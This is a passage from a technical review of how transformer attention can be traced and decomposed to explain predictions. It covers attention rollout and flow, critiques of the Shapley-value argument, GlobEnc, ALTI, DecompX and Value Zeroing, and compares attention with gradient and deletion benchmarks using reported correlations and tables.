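Here I is the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each position gets an extra weight of 0.5 on itself.

Rollout multiplies these tables together, from the last layer L down to the first:

R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

The entry R(i,j) is the product of the weights along each path from position i at the top of the model to token j in the input, summed over all such paths. This would be exactly right for a very simple network in which each layer only replaced x_i with ½·x_i + ½·Σ_j P(i,j)·x_j. The final vector at position i would then be Σ_j R(i,j)·x_j, where x_j is the input vector for token j.

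Flow treats each entry of A as the capacity of a pipe. It finds the most that can run from position i at the top to token j at the bottom if no pipe exceeds its capacity and nothing leaks at the junctions. The narrowest pipe on a path limits how much the path can carry, whereas in rollout every step reduces the amount.

Suppose a left-to-right model has two layers and the text has two tokens. Token 1 can attend only to itself because no token comes before it. The table shows the weights that token 2 gives to tokens 1 and 2.

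| | Attention weights | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Layer 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Two paths lead from the final vector at position 2 back to token 1. One moves to position 1 in layer 2 and stays there in layer 1, with a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The other stays at position 2 in layer 2 and moves to position 1 in layer 1, with a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Rollout therefore gives token 1 a score of 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37 and token 2 a score of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A heatmap of the last layer would show only 0.2 for token 1, because it leaves out the information that position 2 had already received from token 1 in layer 1.

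With flow, the first path can carry 0.1 and the second 0.3, so token 1 gets 0.4. The only path to token 2 can carry 0.7, so token 2 gets 0.7. The scores add up to 1.1 because flow is calculated separately for each token, and both calculations use the same pipe of capacity 0.9. Flow is never smaller than rollout, since the rollout weights are one allowed way to fill the pipes. It is best understood as an upper limit on what could have travelled along the attention weights. Flow is also slower to compute, and by Abnar and Zuidema's count, doubling the length of a text makes rollout take four times as long and flow sixteen times as long.

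### Agreement with deletion and gradients

Abnar and Zuidema's main test used a task with a known answer: predicting whether a verb will be singular or plural from the start of the sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets". They trained a transformer with six layers of eight heads, which made the prediction from a classification token and was right 96 per cent of the time. On 2,000 sentences, they compared the classification token's attention scores with gradients and with a form of deletion that replaces each word with an unknown-word marker. The table gives mean Spearman correlations.

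| Scores compared | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, deletion | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout, deletion | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow, deletion | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention, gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, gradients | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
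| Flow, gradients | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

From layer 2 up, both methods agreed with the other measures much better than raw attention did. Above layer 3, the raw weights were almost uniform, so they could hardly be used to rank the words.

But in this model, the raw weights of layer 1 alone reach 0.69 with deletion, about as high as any of the scores from tracing attention through all six layers.

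The first column also shows how fragile these correlations are. In layer 1, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the added residual connection. For the classification token, this halves the weights on all the words but keeps their order, so only the classification token can move in the ranking. That one move must account for the whole drop in correlation from 0.69 to 0.32.

The correlations with gradients were much weaker for sentiment. In the last layer of a DistilBERT model tested on 100 film-review sentences, they were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Neely and colleagues had similarly little success using rollout to compare DistilBERT's attention with other attribution methods. The strong figures for verbs come from a small model trained for a single grammatical decision, and there is little reason to expect similar figures for other models or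 tasks.

In one of Abnar and Zuidema's example sentences, which the model got wrong, both methods highlight a plural noun that isn't the verb's subject. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that this can explain the error. But in a sentence that the model got right, both methods also give high scores to a distracting noun, "systems", alongside the true subject, "article", so a high score for a distracting noun doesn't always accompany an error.

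Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to use flow to diagnose errors. Translation models sometimes drop a negation, as when a Chinese phrase meaning "unfortunately" came out as "fortunately". If this happened because information about the negation didn't reach the part of the model that writes the translation, flow to the negation word should be lower when the negation is dropped. From English to Chinese, flow from the last layer averaged 0.78 for dropped negations and 0.77 for correctly translated ones. Across the layers they tested and both directions of translation, the correlation between flow and whether the model dropped the negation never exceeded 0.15, while the correlation for raw attention reached 0.23.

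Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the negation reached the decoder. Attention flow can't establish this, because it measures the capacity of connections, and a high-capacity connection may carry very little information. Their result does show that neither kind of score would have helped detect the errors.

### What the Shapley argument proves

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP only approximate Shapley values. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) claimed that attention flow produces them exactly. If so, attention flow would have a theoretical justification that raw attention lacks.

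A Shapley value is defined for a game with a set of players and a payoff function v, where v(S) is what a group S achieves without the others. A player's Shapley value is the average change in payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. It is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that a player who never changes the payoff gets zero and that two players with the same effect get the same value.

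The conditions that define Shapley values are desirable in an explanation. Suppose a review contains two words, either of which would be enough for the verdict. Leave-one-out deletion gives both words a score of zero, because removing either one changes nothing. If the payoff is the model's confidence in the verdict, their Shapley values would be equal and above zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that leave-one-out scores, attention weights and rollout can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases.

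For flow, they treat the tokens of a single layer as players and the total flow through the chosen tokens as the payoff. They argue that tokens in the same layer aren't connected, so blocking one leaves the flow through the others unchanged. A token would then add the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which tokens are chosen, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, showed that this argument is mistaken because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network, even if no pipe joins them directly. In the two-token model, token 1 can carry 0.4 alone and token 2 can carry 0.7 alone, but together they can carry only 1.0. Token 1 therefore adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its true Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Token 2 adds 0.7 or 0.6,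 so its value is 0.65.

A single calculation with both tokens doesn't produce these values either. A total flow of 1.0 can be split into 0.3 through token 1 and 0.7 through token 2, 0.4 and 0.6, or anything in between, and the result depends on which solution the algorithm finds. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) makes the same objection, that the scores aren't unique and so can't be Shapley values.

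Metzger and colleagues repair the claim by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token and redefining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows. By definition, each token then adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens are added, and they themselves call the result trivial. In the example, the payoff for both tokens together becomes 1.1, which is more than the network could carry.

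We would learn little about a model's prediction even from a sound proof, because the payoff in all these games is flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, but they think it reflects the model's confidence. But total flow can't reflect confidence when all the flow starts from one position, such as the classification token. The weights leaving that position add up to 1, and rollout shows that the pipes below can always carry the full amount, so the total is 1 for every text.

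The guarantee that a player with no influence gets zero doesn't help much, either. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so in a model like BERT every token has some flow. BERT's separator token can have a large flow even though its value vectors are short, because the capacities don't depend on those vectors.

### What both methods assume

Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that they make many simplifying assumptions, and later work has cast doubt on most of them. The assumption that the residual connection and attention contribute equally to each new vector is the easiest to check. In the two-token model, rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.37. The score would be 0.68 without a residual connection, and 0.16 if the residual part made up 80 per cent of each new vector. The assumed residual share therefore determines which token ranks first.

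Brunner and colleagues' measurements don't fit an equal split very well. With equal weights, a token would contribute at least half of what is at its own position after the first layer, but its median share of the gradients was 30.6 per cent. Over the next eleven layers that share fell only to about a third of that figure, whereas the part that rollout carries straight up the residual stream would shrink to 1/2,048 of its value. The comparison is rough because gradient shares and rollout scores are different quantities, but *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) also found less mixing than researchers had previously assumed.

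Averaging the heads and multiplying the resulting tables counts every route through the model equally. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so there are about nine trillion ways to pick one head per layer. But a head may write in a direction that a particular head in the next layer doesn't read. Metzger and colleagues also calculated the flow for single heads and found some of the results useful, but they warn that a head may not do the same task as the same-numbered head in the layer below, because each head can read what all the heads in earlier layers wrote.

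Rollout also ignores the value vectors, and tracing through many layers can make this omission worse. In a left-to-right model, any weight that reaches the first token stays there. Suppose every later position gives the first token an average weight of 0.6 in each of 12 layers. Rollout gives the residual connection half the total weight, so each layer moves 30 per cent of the other tokens' remaining weight to the first token. After 12 layers, the other tokens together keep less than 1.4 per cent (0.7 to the twelfth power). If the first token is an attention sink, rollout would attribute almost the whole output to a token that contributes little.

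Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow only on models in which tokens attend in both directions. They warn that both methods favour early tokens when tokens cannot attend to later ones. Metzger and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each flow so that all tokens would score the same if every attention weight were equal. This removes the advantage early tokens get from having more routes through the layers, but an attention sink still scores highly because it receives large weights.

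The feed-forward networks work on each position separately, so they do not move information between positions. However, they can amplify what came from one word and erase what came from another, whereas both methods assume that everything passes through in fixed proportions.

Like raw attention weights, the scores can't be below zero. Neither method uses the layer that turns the final vector into a prediction, so the map for the class "negative" is the same as the map for "positive". Later methods add gradients to get a separate map for each class.

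### Rollout on images

Rollout is common in work on vision transformers, where its scores map which image patches fed into the classification token. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested it on a small 12-layer vision transformer. The model classified defect patterns on silicon wafer maps, and a pretrained version was used to spot defects in product photographs. They set pixels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability, where a smaller area is again better.

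| Ranking of pixels | Wafer maps | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Attention in the last layer only | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |

RISE ignores the model's internals. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records how the output changes. (Its figure for wafers and the random one come from a single training run, in which rollout scored 0.221.)

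Tracing attention through all the layers did better than reading only the last layer in both cases, which supports Abnar and Zuidema's basic idea. RISE did better still, but it needed 4,000 runs of the model per image instead of one. On the photographs, rollout overlapped more with the actual defects than RISE did (0.244 against 0.116, where 1 would be a perfect match), so an inspector would probably find its map more convincing, even though it was worse at finding the pixels that the model used.

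The result for wafers also depends on how the pixels are removed. When Jia and colleagues blurred them instead of setting them to zero, the area for rollout rose from 0.221 to 0.693. The vision transformer with rollout fell from first to third among four pairs of model and method, where the other three were different networks explained with Grad-CAM. They suggest that blurring a small defect leaves enough of it visible for the model to recognise.

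Rollout does worse in other recent comparisons. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches in the order each method ranked them, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and scored the method by the difference between the two resulting curves. Rollout came last of four methods on all three image datasets. It scored 0.27 on ImageNet, where the others scored 0.34 to 0.38, and 0.15 on VOC, where the others scored 0.40 to 0.46.

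*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rollout's maps for a larger vision transformer were very stable when the image changed slightly, but also nearly flat. Repeated multiplication may be partly responsible. Multiplying many tables of positive weights, in which each row adds up to 1, makes the rows of the product increasingly alike. The map for the classification token then comes to resemble the map for every other position, so it gives less information about what that token in particular received.

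## What changes when the whole layer is decomposed, not only the attention weights?

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer, and it leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward network. Since 2021, researchers have replaced these assumptions with measurements. Most of their methods extend the idea behind measuring the length of a weighted contribution by writing a vector as a sum with one part per source, then following each part through the next step of the computation.

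A layer of BERT adds the attention heads' outputs to each token's old vector and normalises the sum. It then passes the result through a feed-forward network, adds the network's output to its input, and normalises again.

### How much of an update comes from other positions

The residual connection is easy to include, because it only adds the old vector x_i to the part that belongs to position i. Normalisation looks harder, since it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that it can still be split exactly. Let t_j be everything that source j adds at position i, summed over the heads, with x_i counted in t_i, and let u be the sum of all the t_j. Then

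LN(u) = Σ_j T_j + β, where T_j = γ ⊙ (t_j − mean(t_j)) / sd(u)

Here γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mixing ratio compares the part from all other positions with the part from the position itself:

r_i = ‖Σ_{j≠i} T_j‖ / (‖Σ_{j≠i} T_j‖ + ‖T_i‖)

The table gives the average ratio, in per cent, on Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages. RoBERTa is a later model with BERT's design but a different training procedure.

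| What the ratio is based on | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Length of contributions | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights with rollout's fixed half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Length, with the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Length, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

A heatmap of BERT's attention weights suggests that almost everything in a new vector comes from other positions. The share estimated by rollout is just under half, and would be exactly half if heads didn't also attend to their own position. The measured share is less than a fifth. It ranges from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent in BERT-base, and averages 37 per cent in the smallest BERT model and 15 per cent in the large one.

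Kobayashi and colleagues give three reasons for the low ratio. The value and output matrices shrink a typical vector slightly in the larger models, heads put much of their attention weight on sources with short vectors, and the scaling vector γ amplifies the residual part more than the rest. In BERT's middle and later layers, the ratio is 19 to 30 per cent at masked positions, where the model has to predict a hidden word from context, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall.

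Even small contributions from other positions accumulate across layers. If 81.2 per cent of each new vector came from its own position in all 12 layers, the part that stayed at the same position throughout would make up about 8 per cent of the final vector. This is close to the 10.7 per cent that Brunner and colleagues measured with gradients, although the two quantities aren't strictly comparable. With rollout's ratio, only 0.03 per cent would remain.

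Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object that the ratio counts everything in the residual stream as the token's own. After the first layer, the residual stream also contains context from earlier layers. The ratio therefore measures how much new mixing a layer does, and a low value doesn't mean that the token's vector contains little context.

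Attention can still be important when the ratio is low. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio explains why other researchers could remove or flatten many heads' attention patterns with little loss in performance. But DistilBERT became much less accurate when Neely and colleagues made its attention weights equal, so a small part of each update can matter a great deal to the prediction.

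### Putting the measured shares into rollout

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the decomposition to the second residual connection and the second normalisation. It leaves out the output of the feed-forward network, which isn't linear, and keeps only its effect on the second normalisation's divisor. It then multiplies the resulting tables of lengths across layers, as rollout does with attention weights, but without the fixed half that rollout assigns to the residual connection.

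They tested each step on versions of BERT trained for sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows the mean Spearman correlation with gradient × input, where each token's score is the length of its gradient × input vector.

| Scores multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
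| Attention weights, fixed half (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Length of contributions | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Length, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Length, with the residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

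On these tasks, standard rollout correlated negatively or hardly at all with the gradients. Measuring the residual share and using vector lengths each improved the correlation, and doing both improved it most. Combining layers also mattered. On SST-2, GlobEnc scores from the last layer alone had a correlation of only 0.41.

The oddest result is that including the first normalisation ruined the scores until the second was included as well, even though the first is a real part of the computation. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalisations have extreme scaling weights in a few coordinates and that these weights counteract each other. They suspect that the second normalisation partly cancels the first. If so, a length measured between the two would depend heavily on a scaling that the second partly reverses.

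The mixing ratio of 18.8 per cent was also measured between the two normalisations. The main conclusion drawn from it still holds, because the ratio without normalisation is similar, at 22.3 per cent.

### Distance from the output instead of length

Two long contributions that cancel both look important if the score is their length. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore score a source by how close its vector lies to the output. Their method is called ALTI. With y_i for the output of the attention step after the first normalisation, the score before rescaling is

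c(i,j) = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_j‖₁)

The subscript 1 means they add up the absolute values of the entries (the Manhattan distance) rather than squaring them, so a few very large coordinates dominate less. They rescale the scores to add up to 1 for each destination, then multiply the tables across layers.

The earlier contributions (1.6, 0), (−1.6, 0) and (0, 0.2) add up to (0, 0.2). With ALTI, the first two each score zero because they are at a distance of 1.8 from an output of length 0.2, so the third source gets the entire score. This describes the net result correctly, but it doesn't show that removing just one of the first two would change the output greatly.

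Closeness can also penalise a source for contributing too much. A vector that points the same way as the output scores zero if it is twice as long, and it gets the same score at 1.5 times the output's length as at half the output's length.

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with rollout and GlobEnc on BERT, using the two deletion scores from DeYoung and colleagues. Each cell shows comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better). The last column is for a task in which the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb.

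| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

Most of the gain comes from using distance instead of length. When Ferrando and colleagues made only this change, keeping the Euclidean measure, comprehensiveness rose from 0.134 to 0.300 on SST-2 and from 0.148 to 0.286 on IMDB. Switching to Manhattan distance added about 0.02 on each dataset. The switch helped more with RoBERTa, raising comprehensiveness on IMDB from 0.203 to 0.266. Adding the second normalisation, which had greatly improved GlobEnc, made almost no difference to ALTI.

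ALTI's rankings agreed more than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting points. This agreement counts in ALTI's favour only if models that make nearly the same predictions also reason in the same way, which is doubtful.

### Carrying the vectors to the classifier

Both GlobEnc and ALTI turn each part into a single non-negative number before moving to the next layer. Suppose "waste" adds (1, 0) to the final vector by one route through the layers and (−1, 0) by another. The two contributions cancel, but multiplying the tables of positive scores adds the scores for both routes, so "waste" still gets a positive score.

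Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. At every layer, they write the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token k:

x_i = Σ_k x_(i⇐k)

A head moves these parts along with the vectors that contain them. Leaving out constants, the part of its output that belongs to token k is

Σ_j α(i,j)·x_(j⇐k) W_V W_O

A weight on the position of "film" therefore passes on whatever that position has already received from "waste", credited to "waste".

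The feed-forward network needs a rule for its activation function, the non-linear step applied to each of its hidden units. Let c_k be token k's part of a unit's input, S the total input and g the activation function. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through zero and the actual output, so token k's part of the output is

c_k·g(S)/S

These parts always add up to the true output, but they may not match how the output would change if a word were removed. For example, one simple activation function returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If two words contribute 2 and −3 to its input, the total is −1 and the output is 0, so both words get a score of zero, even though the output would have been 2 without the second word.

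DecompX uses the same rule to carry the parts through the classifier. Each token then gets a positive or negative score for every class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit. In one MNLI example, the model predicts "entailment", but GlobEnc and ALTI highlight the words "or bolted", which matter for the label "contradiction" and not for "entailment". DecompX separates the words that matter for one label from those that matter for the other.

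To test the scores, the researchers masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell, averaged over different shares of masked tokens. A larger fall indicates better scores. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
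| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX does best on all four datasets, but without the classifier it falls behind ALTI on two of them and behind even GlobEnc on SST-2. So the classifier, which supplies the sign and the class, adds more to the improvement than carrying vectors instead of single numbers does.

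The test also favours methods that give signed scores. Masking a word that counts against the predicted class raises that class's probability, but an unsigned method may still rank the word near the top. The gradient methods in the same comparison had a similar disadvantage, because the researchers reduced each token's gradient scores to a vector length, which has no sign.

### What feed-forward networks do to the map

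Feed-forward networks don't move information between positions, but they can change how much of each source remains in a vector. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this effect changes a map of contribution lengths within a single layer.

They split the output of the activation function g with Integrated Gradients, starting from zero. This gives the same answer here as the rule in DecompX. Integrated Gradients multiplies c_k by the average slope of g between 0 and S, which is g(S)/S because g(0) is 0. The two methods can differ only in how they treat constants.

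The size of the change at each step is 1 minus the Spearman correlation between the maps before and after it, calculated for each text. The feed-forward networks changed the maps by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, so most of the ranking stayed the same. Normalisation changed them more, by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. In BERT, the feed-forward networks changed the maps most in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11.

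Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the feed-forward networks often strengthen links between the pieces of a split word or the words of a fixed expression. The residual connection and normalisation around each network then weaken this effect, so a map drawn straight after the feed-forward network would exaggerate what the whole layer does.

### Setting one value vector to zero

Instead of dividing the output among sources, researchers can remove a source's contribution and compute the layer again. Mohebbi and colleagues do this in a method they call Value Zeroing. They set the value vector of token j to zero in every head of one layer, leave the attention weights as they were, and run the rest of the layer. The score is how far the direction of the new vector at position i differs from the original:

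C(i,j) = 1 − cos(x̃_i, x̃_i without v_j)

This method includes both normalisations and the feed-forward network without approximating any of them. Because the attention weights stay fixed, the removed token's weight doesn't go to the other tokens, as it would if the token were deleted from the text.

The researchers tested the method on sentences in which a single cue word determines the correct answer. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" makes "do" correct and "does" wrong. They collected 4,276 such sentences from BLiMP, a set of grammar tests, and used half for testing. BERT chose the right word 96 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent after further training on the task, so it must have used the cue.

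At the blank, raw attention weights gave the cue words a smaller share of the total score than random numbers did. The lengths of contributions gave them a much larger share. Adding the residual connection and the first normalisation to the lengths made that share almost disappear again. Value Zeroing gave the cue words a larger share than the other methods of measuring mixing did, throughout the layers.

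Part of this contrast probably arises because the scores measure different things. When a length-based score includes the residual connection, most of the score goes to the blank itself, which leaves little for the cue. Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection unchanged, so it measures only what the layer brings in. Earlier layers may also have already copied the cue's information to the blank or to other words, so it is unclear how much a late layer should still take from the cue's position.

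Two further tests don't depend on the overall size of the cue's share. In one, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the vector at the blank whether the answer was singular or plural. They then checked whether a method gave the cue a larger share of the score in the layers where the probe did better. In the other, they used rollout to combine each method's scores across layers and compared the results with the effect of blanking out one word at a time. The table shows Spearman correlations for the further trained model.

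| Method | With the probe, layer by layer | With blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Length of contributions | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Length, residual connection and first normalisation | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing has the highest correlation in both columns. Its lead over plain lengths in the first column means little, because each correlation covers only 12 layers. Its lead in the second column is clearer, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak for a task in which one word decides the answer.

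Modarressi and colleagues found that Value Zeroing performed poorly when they combined its scores across layers and tested them by masking words in sentiment and inference tasks with RoBERTa. They say a mismatch in the set-up may have contributed, but they mainly blame the original test, because blanking out one word at a time misses redundancy. That objection is fair for film reviews but weaker for sentences built around a single cue. It seems more likely that a method can find the right cue in a short grammatical sentence and still rank the words of a review badly. GlobEnc's results vary just as much, from 0.77 with gradients on SST-2 to −0.09 with blanking out words here.

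### What stays fixed, and what it costs

All these methods, like Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, treat the attention weights as fixed, so a word's score leaves out the word's effect on those weights.

The vector methods also keep the normalisation's divisor, sd(u), fixed at its original value. The same shortcut caused large errors in direct logit attribution for GPT-2 small. Value Zeroing recomputes the divisor, but only within one layer, and it still needs rollout to trace influence back to the input.

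DecompX also divides each constant among the tokens, in proportion to the size of the constant's dot product with each token's part. Including the constants barely affects the ranking (0.627 on SST-2 with them and 0.635 without), but leaving them out gives BERT's separator token too much importance, and the scores no longer add up to the logit.

Methods that keep only the lengths of vectors run quickly. Modarressi and colleagues computed all the maps in their GlobEnc comparison for 256 sentences in 5 seconds, while a gradient-based measure of mixing between layers took about two hours. Value Zeroing recomputes each layer's output once for every source token. Methods that keep the full vectors need more memory, because each position needs a separate vector for every input token. For a text of 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 4.1 billion numbers per layer, compared with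 4.1 million for one vector per position, although about half of the 4.1 billion are zero in a model that reads from left to right.

### From BERT to large generative models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from encoders, models such as BERT in which tokens attend in both directions. Modarressi and colleagues didn't have the resources to evaluate DecompX on GPT-2. Kobayashi and colleagues included GPT-2 and OPT in their study of feed-forward networks, but only small versions, with 117 and 125 million parameters.

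*DePass* (2025) also applies decomposition to larger generative models. Like DecompX, its method keeps one part of each vector for every input token. At the end, it takes the dot product of each part with W_y, the learned vector for a possible next token y. The results add up to the logit of y, so each input token gets a signed share of that score. This extends the idea of a source's direct effect through one head to the whole model.

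In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested decomposition methods, which redistribute a logit back through the network. They used sentences where the word that determines the verb's form is known, so the methods' results could be checked against correct answers. The models were BERT, GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA-3. The test therefore includes a modern generative model, but it covers the same narrow kind of grammatical question that Mohebbi and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues had used.

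LLaMA-3 also has a different kind of feed-forward network, which multiplies two sums together. A straight line through zero isn't enough to divide this product among the tokens, so a decomposition needs another rule, and the scores can depend on which rule is used.

Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, doubt that linear approximations suit models that generate text from left to right. Their method combines a measure of influence between tokens across layers, the effect of masking tokens, and second derivatives. Second derivatives can capture interactions between words, as in "not good", which a sum of separate word effects cannot represent. They report that HETA is more faithful than existing methods on several generative models, based partly on a dataset they built.

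## How does attention compare with gradient and deletion methods in benchmarks?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why researchers would go to the trouble of correcting attention weights for vector length, direction and mixing if they only want to learn which input words mattered for a prediction. They observed that most studies of attention as explanation have this aim, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradient, deletion and similar methods were designed for this purpose. They also cover the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight belongs to a single step, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves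 as explanations.

The usual defense of attention is that it takes little extra computation, because the model computes the weights anyway. Bastings and Filippova answer that a gradient needs only one line of code and one backward pass. That holds for plain gradients, but some alternatives need much more computation or memory. Leave-one-out deletion runs the model once more for each token. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, left Integrated Gradients out of their tests on models with 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory.

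A better reply is that the model uses its attention weights, while a gradient describes the effect of a small change that was never made. Benchmarks can test whether this makes attention a better guide to the important words.

### Deletion benchmarks

The early benchmarks removed or masked the top-ranked words. ERASER, by DeYoung and colleagues, measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) masked growing shares of the text, up to 90 per cent, and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance, where a smaller area is better.

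*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied all of these measures to attention and its rivals in two groups of models. The first group included recurrent and convolutional text classifiers with an attention layer, along with two older networks that answer questions about images. The second included two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which also answer questions about images. The researchers removed tokens by cutting them out, zeroing the attention to them, and replacing them with a mask, then averaged the results across the three methods.

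| Ranking | Simpler networks, comprehensiveness | Simpler networks, wrong sign (%) | Transformers, comprehensiveness | Transformers, wrong sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.060 | 42.5 | 0.028 | 46.8 |
| Attention weights | 0.248 | 30.9 | 0.136 | 45.4 |
| Attention × vector length | 0.257 | 24.4 | 0.146 | 42.3 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 12.1 | 0.090 | 50.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.370 | 9.5 | 0.120 | 41.9 |

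On the simpler networks, both gradient methods beat attention weights on comprehensiveness, sufficiency, the area measure and rank correlation with deletion. On the transformers, attention weights beat both gradient methods on all of these except sufficiency, where Integrated Gradients was slightly better. Bastings and Filippova's advice therefore holds for the kind of network on which the dispute began, but not for these transformers. The transformer results cover only questions about images, so they may not apply to text classification.

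### Does the top-ranked word support the prediction?

The "wrong sign" columns come from a test that Liu and colleagues designed. The test removes the token whose score has the largest absolute value. The probability of the predicted class should then fall if the score was positive and rise if it was negative. The columns give the percentage of inputs for which the opposite happened.

Attention weights are never negative, so they fail whenever removing the most attended token makes the model more confident. In the transformers, removing that token raised confidence almost as often as removing a random one. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a Yelp review that the model classifies as negative contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". An attention heatmap can mark both phrases as important, but it can't show that "good service" counts against the prediction.

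The older measures didn't detect this problem. Liu and colleagues grouped inputs by how often an explanation had the wrong sign, and found that scores such as sufficiency were nearly the same in every group. Those measures remove many tokens at once, so one misjudged token at the top of the ranking has little effect on the score.

However, a token can fail the sign test without opposing the prediction. The test counts a change of any size, so a token with almost no effect will fail about half the time. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that such failures explain much of attention's poor result. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, then tried using only the gradient's sign or only its size.

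| Score | Yelp, wrong sign (%) | AG News, wrong sign (%) | VQA 2.0, wrong sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
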